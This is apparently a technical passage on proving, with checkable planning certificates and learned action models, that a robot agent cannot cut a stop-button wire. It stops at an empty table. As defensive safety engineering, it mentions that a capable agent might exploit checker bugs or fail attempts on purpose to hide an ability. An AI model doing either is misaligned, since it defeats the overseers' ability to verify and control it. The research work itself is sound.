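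A step-by-step proof can combine arguments that need different representations, such as *h*² clauses and a decision diagram from merge-and-shrink. If the proof is wrong, the checker can also identify the faulty step. In one extreme case, the new proof took 60 KiB, while the old certificate took 19.2 GiB.

The time and memory limits were the same in both years, but the second experiment used 697 problems. "Solved" in this table means solved by the ordinary planner without certificates.

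| Search | Year | Solved | Certified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*max | 2017 | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| *h*max | 2018 | 211 | 168 | 167 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 2017 | 223 | 191 | 155 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 2018 | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| *h*² | 2018 | 183 | 177 | 177 |
| Clause learning | 2018 | 385 | 386 | 383 |

Clause learning, a method by Steinmetz and Hoffmann, did best by a wide margin, and certification added almost no overhead. The method generalises *h*ᵐ by tracking selected sets of facts instead of all sets up to a given size, and it adds sets as the search runs into dead ends.

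The program also provided the best argument for checking. The checker at first rejected its proofs in two families of problems. Eriksson and colleagues found that the program didn't calculate what its paper described, because it also used mutexes, which the proofs left out. Once they added the mutexes, the proofs passed. The original verdicts had been correct, but nobody could have known that from the published description of the method.

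### Proofs that count, and proofs about time

In the example with twenty locks and nineteen breakable keys, the wire is safe because the number of open locks plus the number of unbroken keys never exceeds nineteen. Writing that statement as clauses takes about 69 billion lines.

In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), Dold, Helmert and colleagues use certificates made of inequalities, in which each fact counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The statement about keys is then a single line. The certificate also contains a proof of each of the three conditions, and an existing program, VeriPB, can check these proofs.

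These certificates prove that no plan costs less than a chosen bound. If every action costs 1, a bound of eleven shows that the robot needs at least eleven actions to change the protected fact, which is enough if the robot resets after every ten. To rule out plans of any length, the engineers can set the cost of every action to 0 and prove that no plan costs less than 1. Dold and colleagues argue that, for the searches they study, producing the proof increases the running time by at most a constant factor, but they report no measurements. Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, has since proved that the certificate format is sound, using the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

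Planners for models in which actions take time would need major changes to produce short certificates. Wang and Abdulaziz instead translate the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks. A model checker examines the network and produces a certificate, which a program verified in Isabelle/HOL then checks. They also verified the translation by proving that every valid plan corresponds to a run of the network, so if no run reaches the goal, there is no valid plan.

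This took 43,000 lines of Isabelle. With 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory per problem, the system proved 75 of 397 problems unsolvable, while the best unverified tool proved 146. The system proved 68 of 240 problems unsolvable in a family about robots moving pallets on limited batteries, but none of 128 in a closely related family where the batteries last longer.

The proof also assumes that an action never overlaps with another copy of itself. Engineers should check this assumption, because a robot that can start the same motor twice may not satisfy it.

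### The order of work

The engineers should begin with the cheapest test and stop as soon as one produces a certificate that passes the check.

The engineers can start with *h*¹, since a planner may run it anyway while preparing the model. They can then try *h*², mutex groups, clauses of two conditions and the Petri-net equations, which succeed on different problems. If the protected fact is still undecided, they can track larger sets of facts, preferably sets selected as in clause learning.

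The last resort is a full search, either forward from the starting state until it has covered every reachable state, or backward from the states in which the protected fact has changed. A backward search collects every state from which the agent could bring about the change. If the starting state isn't in this collection, the set of all states outside it is a certificate, because no action leads from a state outside the collection to one inside.

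A full search can end in three ways:

- **A certificate.** The checker accepts it, and the engineers can claim that the change is unreachable in the model.
- **A plan.** This shows, action by action, how the agent could make the change. Existing plan validators such as VAL can confirm it.
- **A timeout.** The search runs out of time or memory, and the engineers can claim neither that the agent can make the change nor that it cannot.

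In the 2017 experiment, the *h*max search gave no verdict on 490 of the 702 problems, every one of which was unsolvable. A timeout would have looked the same on a solvable problem, so it does not show that a problem is unsolvable.

A verdict without a verified certificate should be treated like a timeout. The *h*max search solved 212 problems, but 89 of those verdicts had no verified certificate. In such cases the engineers have only the planner's verdict, which they wanted to avoid relying on. They can still try to get a smaller certificate from another tool or write one by hand.

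### What still has to be trusted

A certificate removes the need to trust the analyser, but the engineers must still trust the parser, the program that fills in the action templates, the checker and the model.

The parser turns the model file into facts and actions. If it misreads a delete effect, the checker will check the wrong model. The engineers' own rewriting carries the same risk. For example, a claim that the agent has no influence on the stop button relies on a paired model, and a mistake in the pairing can make a false claim provable.

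Grounding, or filling in the templates, is a larger concern because planners use complicated shortcuts to do it. Nicodemus notes in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (2026) that the existing systems for these certificates all leave parsing and grounding to Fast Downward. Suppose the hatch has no spring, but a bug in the translator drops pull-lever as useless. The hatch never opens in the remaining model, so the checker accepts a certificate that the wire is safe, although the robot can cut it in three steps.

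Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, address this trust gap for problems written in first-order logic. Their grounder records each step of the translation, and a separate program checks the record. Checking took within a small constant factor of the time needed for grounding. Their tool does not read planning models, but the approach could carry over to them.

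In the meantime, engineers with a small enough model can avoid relying on the shortcuts by writing a short program that fills in the templates in every possible way, then checking the certificate against that full list. They must also restore any facts that the translator removed because they never change, and add a line to the certificate for each fact that *h*¹ ruled out. These lines make the actions that *h*¹ discarded inapplicable, so those actions pass the check.

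The checker can have bugs too. While working on a verified replacement for Helve, Eriksson's checker for the proof system, Nicodemus found a critical bug in it. One rule was supposed to check that one set of actions is contained in another, but because of a wrong variable name, Helve compared the second set with itself, so the check always passed. A proof could then show that no action in an empty list leaves the starting state and extend this to every action in the model, which would "prove" almost any problem unsolvable. Helve happens to reject the simplest version of this proof for another reason, but Nicodemus explains that it can be adapted to particular problems.

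In ordinary planning, someone would probably discover such a bug by noticing a strange result. The bug matters more if whoever supplies the certificate has a reason to cheat. In principle, a sound checker lets engineers accept a certificate from anyone, even from the agent whose limits the certificate describes, but a capable agent might look for exactly this kind of flaw.

When Nicodemus defended the thesis in January 2026, the soundness proof was finished, but the new checker could not yet handle any of the representations of sets. According to the project's package page, *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, the validator is now implemented and verified and runs from the command line.

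A verified checker still relies on ordinary software and hardware. Wang and Abdulaziz list the parser, the grounder, the core of Isabelle, the program that turns verified definitions into code, the compiler, and the computer itself. The model checker isn't on the list because a mistake in it would only produce a certificate that fails the check. It also doesn't matter that AI wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend their system to numerical quantities, because Isabelle checked those lines like any others. People still have to read the definitions and the final theorem, because Isabelle cannot check whether they express what the engineers meant.

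The same is true of the action model. The checker confirms that the listed actions cannot cut the wire, but it would accept the same certificate if the engineers had left an action off the list.

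## When the action model is learned from observation

Writing an action model by hand is slow and easy to get wrong, so researchers have developed programs that learn one from records of what an agent did. These records are always incomplete, and a learned model usually differs from what the agent can actually do. For a safety proof, whether the model allows more or less than the agent can do matters more than the size of the difference.

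A transition consists of a state, an action taken there and the resulting state. A pessimistic model contains only real transitions but may lack some. An optimistic model contains every real transition and perhaps some false ones.

If no sequence of actions in an optimistic model changes a protected fact, the agent cannot change it, because the model contains every real transition. A pessimistic model can lead to a false certificate, because it may lack a transition that the agent could use to change the fact.

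The two models differ most when there are no observations. The pessimistic model then has no actions, so every test yields a proof that the agent can change nothing, even if that is false. The optimistic model allows any action to have any effect, so no test can prove that there is something the agent cannot change.

A pessimistic model, by contrast, is the right one to search for evidence of danger. It contains only real transitions, so any plan it yields for cutting the wire will work.

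| Model | It contains a plan that changes X | X is unreachable in it |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | The agent can change X | Undecided |
| Optimistic | Undecided | The agent cannot change X |

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, recommend learning both models for this reason. They call the pessimistic model "sound" and the optimistic one "complete", and other researchers call the pessimistic model "safe". These names can mislead a safety engineer. "Safe" here means that plans made with the model will work, and such a plan could disable the stop button.

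### Learning only what is certain

The best-known family of pessimistic learners is Safe Action Model learning, or SAM. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) wanted plans that cannot fail, for cases where the agent gets no second try. One of their examples is a team of tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient.

Their program reads records of successful runs in which every fact is visible. Here a condition is a fact or its negation, and a state *s* lists every condition that is true in it. If an action *a* led from *s* to *s′* in each of several successes, then

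pre(*a*) ⊆ ⋂ *s*  and  ⋃ (*s′* \ *s*) ⊆ eff(*a*) ⊆ ⋂ *s′*.

A precondition must have been true before every successful execution of the action. An effect must have been true after every successful execution, and anything that changed must be an effect. The program then makes the most cautious choice, requiring every condition that could be a precondition and including only the effects it has seen.

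Stern and Juba prove that every transition in the learned model is also possible in the real environment. The model can lack an effect of an action only if that effect was already true before every observed successful execution of the action. The model then also requires it as a precondition, so it is still true afterwards.

At first, this caution rules out many actions that would work. In one example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package there and takes it to C. After this run, the learned model allows the truck to drive from A to B only if the package is at B. The program drops this requirement only when it observes the truck making the same trip with the package somewhere else.

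*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extends the method to action templates, so the program can apply what it learns from one observed drive to every truck and every pair of places. On twelve sets of competition problems, the extended method learned the true model from at most two runs. The paper also proves that no other method with the same guarantee can allow more plans from the same observations.

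*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the method to conditional effects, and *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) extends it to numerical quantities. All versions protect plans by leaving transitions out. In a farming problem in the numerical study, even after 80 recorded runs, no learner's model allowed actions in more than about 90% of the states where they would have worked. A planner that uses such a model misses some plans, and an engineer who uses it to prove that a wire is safe cannot tell whether the missing transitions include the one that leads to the wire.

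### Keeping every model that fits

Aineto and Scala track the version space, which is the set of all action models that agree with the observations. They also use failed attempts to take an action in a state where it isn't applicable.

The program doesn't store the models one by one. For each action, it keeps four records:

- **Longest precondition list:** every condition that could still be a precondition. It starts with all conditions.
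- **Shortest precondition lists:** the least the action might require. At the start there is one such list, and it is empty.
- **Certain effects:** this record starts empty.
- **Possible effects:** this record starts with all conditions.

Each observation narrows the gap between what is certain and what is possible:

| Observation | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Remove from the longest list every condition that was false beforehand. Discard any shortest list that contains such a condition. | Add everything that changed to the certain effects. Remove everything that was false afterwards from the possible effects. |
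| Failure | Replace each shortest list that was satisfied with longer ones. Each adds one condition that was false and is still on the longest list. | No change |

The pessimistic model uses the longest list and the certain effects, as SAM does. In the optimistic model, an action is applicable if any of its shortest lists is satisfied. It always has its certain effects and may have any of the possible ones. Aineto and Scala prove that this model contains exactly the transitions that at least one model in the version space allows. If the true model is in the version space, the optimistic model contains every real transition, so a proof that succeeds is valid however few observations there have been. More observations make a proof more likely to succeed.

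The optimistic model can mix guesses that contradict each other. For example, walking to the panel may shut the hatch in one step but not in the next. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) uses a similar shortcut, keeping every action that some hypothesis allows, and notes that the result may match no single hypothesis. The extra transitions can prevent some proofs, but any proof that succeeds is still valid.

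Aineto and Scala tested both models on four sets of competition problems: the blocks world, parcel deliveries with drivers, lifts and satellites. A planner solved 20 random problems in each set, and every step of its plans counted as a success. To get failures, they tried random actions in the states that the plans passed through. The original problems were too easy, with nothing new to observe after the second one, so they added parameters to the actions. Each set then had between 64 and 169 different successes and between 166 and 903 failures. The program learned from half of these and predicted which of the other half would succeed.

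The optimistic model usually had the higher F1 score at first, and the pessimistic model overtook it later. F1 penalises a model both for rejecting real transitions and for accepting false ones. But in an unreachability proof, rejecting a real transition can make the result false, while accepting a false one can only leave the question undecided. The optimistic model never rejects a real transition, but the experiment did not measure how often it is precise enough to prove that something is unreachable.

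### Learning the hatch model

Suppose the engineers write cut-wire by hand, with its usual preconditions at-panel and hatch-open, and let the program learn the other three actions. The robot starts at the lever with the hatch shut. It walks to the panel, walks back and pulls the lever. All three actions succeed, and the hatch is shut before each one.

| Action | Pessimistic preconditions | Certain effects | Other possible effects |
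|---|---|---|---|
| go-panel | at-lever, not at-panel, not hatch-open, not wire-cut | at-panel, not at-lever | not hatch-open, not wire-cut |
| go-lever | at-panel, not at-lever, not hatch-open, not wire-cut | at-lever, not at-panel | not hatch-open, not wire-cut |
| pull-lever | at-lever, not at-panel, not hatch-open, not wire-cut | hatch-open | at-lever, not at-panel, not wire-cut |

In the pessimistic model, the robot cannot walk anywhere while the hatch is open, because nobody has seen it do so. It can reach the same three states as in the true model, and wire-cut is in none of them. A checker would accept a certificate that the wire is safe.

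The three observations would have been identical if the hatch had no spring. Without the spring, the robot could pull the lever, walk to the panel and cut the wire, but the program would have learned the same pessimistic model and the checker would have accepted the same certificate.

The optimistic model leaves wire-cut undecided, because it contains two plans for cutting the wire:

1. Pull the lever and walk to the panel, with the hatch staying open. Nobody has yet seen what walking does to an open hatch.
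2. Walk to the panel and pull the lever from there. Nobody has yet seen that this is impossible.

The robot has just opened the hatch, so the engineers can test the first plan by sending the robot to the panel. If the spring shuts the hatch, "not hatch-open" becomes a certain effect of go-panel, which rules out the plan. If the hatch stays open, the danger is real, and the pessimistic model then contains the plan too.

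To test the second plan, the engineers tell the robot to pull the lever while it is at the panel, and the attempt fails. Two conditions on pull-lever's longest list were false then, at-lever and "not at-panel", so pull-lever requires at least one of them. The failure doesn't show which, but both are false whenever the robot is at the panel. Wire-cut is now unreachable in the optimistic model, after four successes and one failure.

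More successes could not have replaced that failure, because a success never lengthens a shortest precondition list. An action that has never failed keeps its empty list, so it is applicable in every state in the optimistic model. A proof that relies on a learned action being impossible in some state therefore needs a record of that action failing. Operators and planners try to avoid failures, so logs of ordinary work contain few of them, and the engineers will usually have to cause some on purpose.

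### Running the tests on an optimistic model

An optimistic model has alternative preconditions and uncertain effects, which most of the reachability tests do not accept. The engineers can translate it into an ordinary action model in three steps. Aineto and Scala don't describe this translation, but it follows from their definitions.

1. Add a complementary fact for every fact, so that each negated condition becomes a fact of its own.
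2. Split each action into one version for each of its shortest precondition lists.
3. Let each version make true everything the action might make true, and make false only what the action certainly makes false.

A fact and its complement can now be true at the same time. This doesn't invalidate a proof, because all preconditions now require facts to be true, and an extra true fact can never make an action inapplicable. In the hatch example, pull-lever becomes two actions, one requiring at-lever and the other the complement of at-panel. The *h*² test, which tracks pairs of facts, then proves that the wire is safe.

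When many failures produce a very large number of shortest lists, the engineers can ignore some of the failures. Ignoring an observation only adds models to the version space, so any proof that still succeeds is valid. *ASCAL*, a public program by pablocopete, implements the learning method.

### When successes are enough

Because an effect must be true after every success, a single success can rule out an unsafe effect. If wire-cut is false after an action succeeds, the action does not have the effect of making wire-cut true. This holds in every state, including states where nobody has tried the action, provided that its effects are unconditional.

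The wire is therefore safe if every action has succeeded at least once with wire-cut false afterwards. The engineers don't need to observe any failures or know any preconditions. A robot with 500 commands needs at most 500 such successes, however many states it can reach. In the hatch example, one such success each is enough to show that go-panel, go-lever and pull-lever never cut the wire directly.

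Action templates need more care because SAM generalizes from one object to another. Suppose the robot has a template "cut cable *c*" and the engineers have watched it cut a spare cable. SAM would infer that the template can cut any cable, including the stop button's. A program that learned each cable's action separately would have no successful observation of cutting the stop button's cable, so it could not infer what that action does.

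The shortcut is dangerous when effects are conditional. For example, the operator's press event can always occur but does nothing when the office is locked. If the program observed it only while the office was locked, it would infer that pressing the button never has any effect.

Some control software causes the same mistake by recording a command as completed as soon as the robot accepts it. If the robot accepts "cut the wire" while standing at the lever, the wire stays whole but the log records a success. The program would then infer that cut-wire can never cut the wire. The log therefore has to record failed attempts as failures.

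### Actions that nobody has seen succeed

The most dangerous actions are often ones the engineers have never seen succeed. SAM leaves out any action that doesn't appear in its records, which amounts to assuming the robot can never take it. In the optimistic model, the same action has no preconditions and could have any effect.

Suppose the program also has to learn cut-wire, instead of the engineers writing it by hand. Until the action succeeds once, each failure rules it out only in the exact state where it failed. The action might still be applicable in any other state, because its preconditions might describe exactly that state. The robot must therefore try and fail to cut the wire in all three reachable states: at the lever with the hatch shut, at the lever with the hatch open, and at the panel with the hatch shut. Three attempts are easy, but a larger model may have billions of reachable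 states.

A single success shortens the longest precondition list to the conditions that were true when the action succeeded. The engineers could get one by putting an identical robot at an open hatch in a workshop and letting it cut a dummy wire. If they then shut the hatch, leave everything else the same and see the action fail, the program can infer that hatch-open is a precondition, because every other condition on the list was true. In general, after one success, the engineers can establish *k* preconditions with *k* failures, however many states there are, if each failure happens in a state where just one of those conditions is missing.

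Engineers can instead write the dangerous actions by hand, as in the first version of the example. They often know exactly what a cutting tool requires, even when they are unsure how a hatch behaves.

### What the guarantee assumes

The optimistic model is certain to contain every real transition only if the true model is in the version space. That requires several things:

- **Determinism:** the same action in the same state always has the same result.
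- **Full observation:** the record shows every fact before and after each action.
- **No noise:** the record contains no errors, including about whether an attempt succeeded.
- **The right vocabulary:** the facts and the form of the model are rich enough to describe what really happens. In Aineto and Scala's method, an action's preconditions must all hold at once and its effects are unconditional.

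Observations sometimes show that an assumption is false. Suppose the robot walks to the panel twice, with the hatch open at the start of each trip, and the spring shuts the hatch the first time but sticks the second. The first trip makes "not hatch-open" a certain effect of go-panel, and the second rules it out as an effect. No candidate model fits both trips, so the version space is empty. Aineto and Scala explain that this means either that the data are noisy or that the true model was never among the candidates.

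A program has to stop with an error when this happens. If it went on to build the optimistic model, go-panel would have no possible transitions, because no remaining model allows any. The robot could never reach the panel in that model, so the test would report that the wire is safe just after the engineers had watched the spring fail.

A non-empty version space is weaker evidence. If the spring sticks once in ten thousand trips and the record contains fifty trips, the program will probably find nothing wrong.

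### Guarantees about typical problems

SAM also has a statistical guarantee, which is easy to mistake for a proof of unreachability. Stern and Juba assume that new problems come from the same source as the recorded runs. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the learned model is good enough to solve all but a fraction *ε* of the solvable problems, provided that the number of runs is at least

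(2 ln *d* · |*A*| / *ε*) · (|*X*| + log₂(2|*A*| / *δ*)).

Here |*A*| is the number of actions, |*X*| the number of variables and *d* the largest number of values a variable can have. Guarantees of this type are called probably approximately correct. For the hatch example, with *ε* and *δ* both at 5%, the formula gives 1,256 runs. Juba and colleagues' version for templates doesn't depend on the number of objects, and gives 324 runs for a small delivery problem with the same *ε* and *δ*.

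Stern and Juba bound the probability that the planner is wrong when it reports that there is no plan. If a fraction *μ* of problems are solvable, that probability is at most *εμ* / (1 − (1 − *ε*)*μ*). When half the problems are solvable and *ε* is 5%, this bound is a little under 5%.

The guarantee does not imply that the wire is at least 95% likely to be safe, because it averages over the problems people usually set, while a planner searching for a way to the wire will use a rare transition whenever it helps. Suppose the recorded runs are ordinary deliveries, and the robot walks to the panel with the hatch open in one run out of a million. A model that lacks this transition fails on about one delivery in a million, far fewer than the 5% the guarantee allows. But if the hatch has no spring, that transition is the only one missing from a plan to cut the wire.

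The newest work in the SAM family has the same limit. In *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, Deng and Juba (2026) learn models of actions with random results. They guarantee that, with high probability, the model contains plans for goals drawn from the same source as the examples, but those goals are unlikely to include disabling a stop button.

Random results also make unreachability harder to establish. In *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, Juba and Stern learn a range that very likely contains the true value of each probability. But the wire is safe only if the probability of a dangerous result is exactly zero, and observation alone cannot show that. Suppose the spring has shut the hatch on all 1,000 observed trips. If it failed on 0.3% of trips, it would still have a 5% chance of producing that record. A robot free to repeat the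 trip 1,000 times would then have a 95% chance of finding the hatch open at least once.

### Hidden facts

Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, extend SAM to records in which some facts are hidden some of the time. They show that if one fact is always hidden, no pessimistic model can allow any action, because every action might depend on that fact. They therefore assume a minimum chance *η* of seeing a relevant fact both before and after an action. The number of runs needed is then proportional to 1/*η*.

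An optimistic learner has the opposite difficulty, since any action might change a fact that is always hidden. If that fact is the protected one, no proof is possible. But the shortcut based on successes still works when the protected fact is visible, even if most others are hidden. Under one of Le and colleagues' rules, a condition seen to be false after an action is not an effect of that action, whatever else is hidden. Engineers with only one sensor should therefore use it to check the stop button's wire after every action.

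*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning action models from sequences of images, some of which are missing or unclear. Across six sets of problems, the method consistently recovered the relevant parts of the true model. That is impressive for planning, but a proof needs a model that includes every real transition, and a mostly correct model may still omit one.

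### Noise

In a version space, one false record can eliminate the true model. False failures are especially dangerous, because the optimistic model relies on failures to rule actions out. If the robot once failed to cut the wire because its tool's battery was flat, and the model has no fact for the battery, the program will conclude that cutting is impossible in that state. The engineers would discover the mistake only if the robot later succeeded there and the version space became empty.

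Engineers can reduce the risk by ignoring any failure they haven't reproduced several times, since ignoring observations never makes a proof invalid. Repetition doesn't help if the agent decides how hard to try, because an agent that wanted to hide an ability could fail every time. The engineers therefore need to control the attempts themselves.

Methods designed for noise usually lack the guarantee. Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, review several learners, including one for noisy records, and note that none guarantees that plans will work. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a method that learns conditional effects from a small number of noisy interactions. It completed more tasks than earlier methods on six sets of benchmark problems and also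 worked on two tasks with a real robot arm. These results don't show whether the learned models contained every real transition.

### Numbers

In *Learning Numeric Action Models with Anytime Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2026) extend their method to models with numeric quantities, such as weight or battery charge. Their program again produces a pessimistic and an optimistic model at every stage of learning if the preconditions and effects are linear. This is the most suitable learning method so far for a stop button that depends on numbers.

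Mordoch and colleagues also maintain two numerical models, and prove that failed actions do not improve the pessimistic one. Suppose a gripper has lifted boxes of 2 kg and 8 kg. The pessimistic model allows only weights from 2 kg to 8 kg. If the gripper then fails to lift 12 kg, that model stays the same because it already excluded 12 kg, but an optimistic model can now exclude 12 kg and everything heavier.

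However, the model that Mordoch and colleagues call optimistic can lack real transitions. It places the limit between the successes and the nearest failure, at about 10 kg in this example, although the gripper might be able to lift 11 kg. It also treats every possible effect as certain. In the model learned from the three successes in the hatch example, walking to the panel would always shut the hatch, and pulling the lever would always leave the robot at the lever. Wire-cut would be unreachable in this model even if the hatch had no spring. Mordoch and colleagues use the model to help an agent explore, where a missing transition only slows the agent down. Before engineers base a safety proof on a model described as optimistic, they should check that its learning method is guaranteed to include every real transition.

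## When the action model leaves things out

An engineer can forget an action, a learning program can miss an effect, and a language model can invent a precondition. Only some of these mistakes can let a certificate pass the check when the agent can really change the protected fact. Engineers can work out in advance which ones.

### Which mistakes matter

If no precondition requires a fact to be false, as in the hatch example, a mistake in the action model can invalidate a certificate only if it makes the model allow less than the world does.

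| Part of the model | Can break a certificate | Cannot break a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A real action is missing | The model has an action the agent cannot perform |
| Preconditions | The model has one that the world does not enforce | A real one is missing |
| Add effects | A real one is missing | The model has one that never happens |
| Delete effects | The model has one that does not happen | A real one is missing |

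Omitting a true fact from the starting state can invalidate a certificate, but including a false one cannot. The same is true of add effects.

To prove this, suppose the model makes only mistakes from the right-hand column. Then every real action *a* has a counterpart *a′* in the model with

pre(*a′*) ⊆ pre(*a*),  add(*a*) ⊆ add(*a′*)  and  del(*a′*) ⊆ del(*a*).

Let the agent take any sequence of real actions, and follow the counterparts in the model. At the start, every fact that is true in the world is also true in the model. Suppose this still holds just before some action *a*, so that the real state *s* is contained in the model's state *s′*. The preconditions of *a* are in *s*, so those of *a′* are in *s′* and the model allows *a′*. Afterwards,

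(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*) ⊆ (*s′* \ del(*a′*)) ∪ add(*a′*),

because the model deletes no more than the world does and adds no less. So the model's state contains the real one after every action. If the agent could make wire-cut true in the world, wire-cut would also become true in the model, and a valid certificate rules that out. Delete relaxation relies on the same argument, with every delete removed at once.

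Engineers can even leave a fact out of the model, as long as they remove it everywhere. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, use this to explain to people why a planning problem has no solution. They remove facts until they have the simplest version that is still unsolvable. Every plan for the full model also works in the simpler one, so anything impossible in the simpler model is also impossible in the full one. Leaving the battery out of a hatch model is harmless because a robot that never runs out of charge can do everything the real one can.

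The table does not apply directly when an action requires a fact to be false. Suppose cut-wire works only while the alarm is off, and the engineers forget to model that pulling the lever disarms the alarm. The table lists a missing delete effect as harmless, but this one is what lets the robot use cut-wire. If the engineers first replace the condition "alarm-armed is false" with a complementary fact, alarm-off, the missing delete effect becomes a missing add effect and the table applies again.

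Proofs that the agent has no influence on X need similar care because they use two copies of the model. Suppose the engineers forget that the stop button works only while the office is open. Pressing the button then works in both copies, even if the agent has locked the office in one of them, so the agent wrongly passes the test. Any cautious simplification should therefore come after the copies are paired. If the engineers drop the condition at that point, the button can work in one copy and not in the other, so the test returns "undecided".

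### What the hatch certificate rests on

To find out which lines of a model a proof relies on, the engineers can remove each precondition and delete in turn and repeat the test. The hatch model has eight. Removing any one of these six makes wire-cut reachable:

| Line of the model | What it claims about the world | Plan if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| go-panel deletes at-lever | Walking to the panel takes the robot out of reach of the lever | go-panel, pull-lever, cut-wire |
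| go-panel deletes hatch-open | The hatch shuts as the robot walks over | pull-lever, go-panel, cut-wire |
| go-lever deletes at-panel | Walking to the lever takes the robot out of reach of the panel | go-panel, go-lever, pull-lever, cut-wire |
| pull-lever requires at-lever | The robot cannot work the lever from a distance | go-panel, pull-lever, cut-wire |
| cut-wire requires at-panel | The tool cannot reach the wire from elsewhere | pull-lever, cut-wire |
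| cut-wire requires hatch-open | The tool cannot cut through a shut hatch | go-panel, cut-wire |

The other two lines are the preconditions of go-panel and go-lever, and the engineers can drop both at once. How the robot gets to the panel doesn't matter, as long as arriving there shuts the hatch and puts the lever out of reach.

Effects missing from the model can also matter. The four actions could have twelve more add effects, and seven of these would each make wire-cut reachable if added alone. Three of the seven only cancel deletes in the table. The other four give the engineers more claims to test: that neither walk cuts the wire by itself, and that pulling the lever neither cuts it nor brings the robot within reach of the panel.

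Removing lines one at a time, and restoring each before trying the next, can be falsely reassuring when a model has two independent protections. Suppose cut-wire also requires a blade that the robot can never get. The engineers could then drop any single line without losing the proof, because either the hatch or the missing blade is enough to protect the wire. It is better to leave each line out for good if the proof survives without it, then try the next. The proof needs every line that remains at the end. Trying the lines in a different order may produce a second set. If the two sets have no line in common, no single false line can make the wire reachable.

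Repeating a full reachability test for every line of a large model may take too long. The engineers can instead change one action and check whether the changed action breaks the existing certificate. If it doesn't, the certificate doesn't depend on that line.

### Models with listed doubts

Sometimes the author of a model knows where it might be wrong. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, by Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, uses an idea of Garland and Lesh to let the model's author record such doubts. Besides its ordinary preconditions and effects, each action has lists of possible preconditions, add effects and delete effects. In their example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that stops it lifting heavy balls, so "the ball is light" is a possible precondition of picking one up. The gripper may also be dirty, so "the ball is dirty" is a possible add effect.

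Each doubt can turn out either way, so *K* doubts give 2ᴷ complete models. Nguyen and colleagues assume that one of these models is correct and look for plans with high robustness, which is the total probability of the models in which a plan works. In one example, three doubts give eight models, and a plan that works in six of them has a robustness of 3/4 if all eight are equally likely. Later work often cites the journal article on this method, Nguyen's *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (2017).

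A safety proof has a stricter aim, because a plan for cutting the wire is dangerous even if it works in only one of the models. The engineers can cover all the models by testing one, in which every possible add effect happens and every possible precondition and delete is ignored. By the rule above, this model allows at least as much as any of the others. Weber and Bryce (2011), in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, use the same optimistic reading and note that a goal that is unreachable under it is unreachable under every interpretation. According to *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018), most planners for incomplete models also start from this reading, in order to find every plan that might work.

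The optimistic reading is also one of the 2ᴷ models, the one in which every doubt is resolved in the agent's favour. So if wire-cut is reachable in it, at least one model that the author considers possible allows the robot to cut the wire. Aineto and Scala's optimistic model doesn't guarantee this, because it can combine guesses that contradict each other.

Suppose the engineers mark hatch-open as a possible delete of go-panel and at-lever as a possible precondition of pull-lever. The optimistic reading then allows the same two plans for cutting the wire as the optimistic model that was learned from three successes. One plan fails only if go-panel really deletes hatch-open, and the other fails only if pull-lever really requires at-lever, so the engineers have to confirm both.

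Weber and Bryce's planner, DeFault, works out such conditions automatically. As it builds a plan, it attaches a formula to each fact and action, describing which combinations of uncertain details in the model would make the plan fail at that point. DeFault uses the formulas to choose plans that fail in few interpretations of the model. Safety engineers could instead take a plan that disables the stop button and use its formulas to find what they would have to confirm to rule that plan out.

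### Omissions nobody listed

Nguyen and colleagues assume that a fact missing from all of an action's lists neither affects the action nor changes because of it. The optimistic reading relies on the same assumption, so it doesn't protect against omissions that nobody suspected.

The robot may have an action that the engineers don't know about, such as throwing a tool at the lever from across the room. Someone may leave a crate near the panel, and the robot can wedge it in the hatch. A proof from action templates covers any number of objects of the types already in the model, but a crate would be a new type, with new actions. Walking to the panel may usually shut the hatch but leave it open when the robot is dragging a cable through it. The engineers could have marked the delete as only possible if they had thought of the cable, but without the cable in the model, the delete looks certain.

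Leaving a variable out of the model does not by itself invalidate a proof. The battery could be left out because it only restricts the robot, but leaving out the cable can invalidate the proof because the cable stops a delete from happening.

*Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) tries to reason about properties that a model doesn't mention. In a packing example, it considers every combination of two items having or lacking an unnamed property, then looks for the plan most likely to succeed across the resulting candidate models. This can improve a plan, but an unlikely model outside the candidates could still contain a way to the wire.

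The engineers also can't solve the problem by listing every conceivable effect as possible, because then no test could prove anything. They have to decide which effects are physically impossible, and the proof depends on those decisions being right.

### Planning models written by language models

Language models can now write most of a planning model from a description in plain English. Researchers usually test this by describing a correct model in words, asking a language model to reconstruct it, and comparing the result with the original.

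Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, collected 1,801 planning files and kept 103 good ones. Their descriptions name each action and explain roughly what it does, but leave out its exact preconditions and effects. The best of 16 language models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65% on preconditions and 67% on effects after three chances to correct its syntax, on a measure that penalises missing and invented lines alike. The researchers also examined the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hand. Of 101 planning models, 24 were correct, 12 had syntax errors and 65 had errors of meaning. They classified 91 errors of meaning, which can be sorted by the rule:

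| Error | Number | Could it break a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
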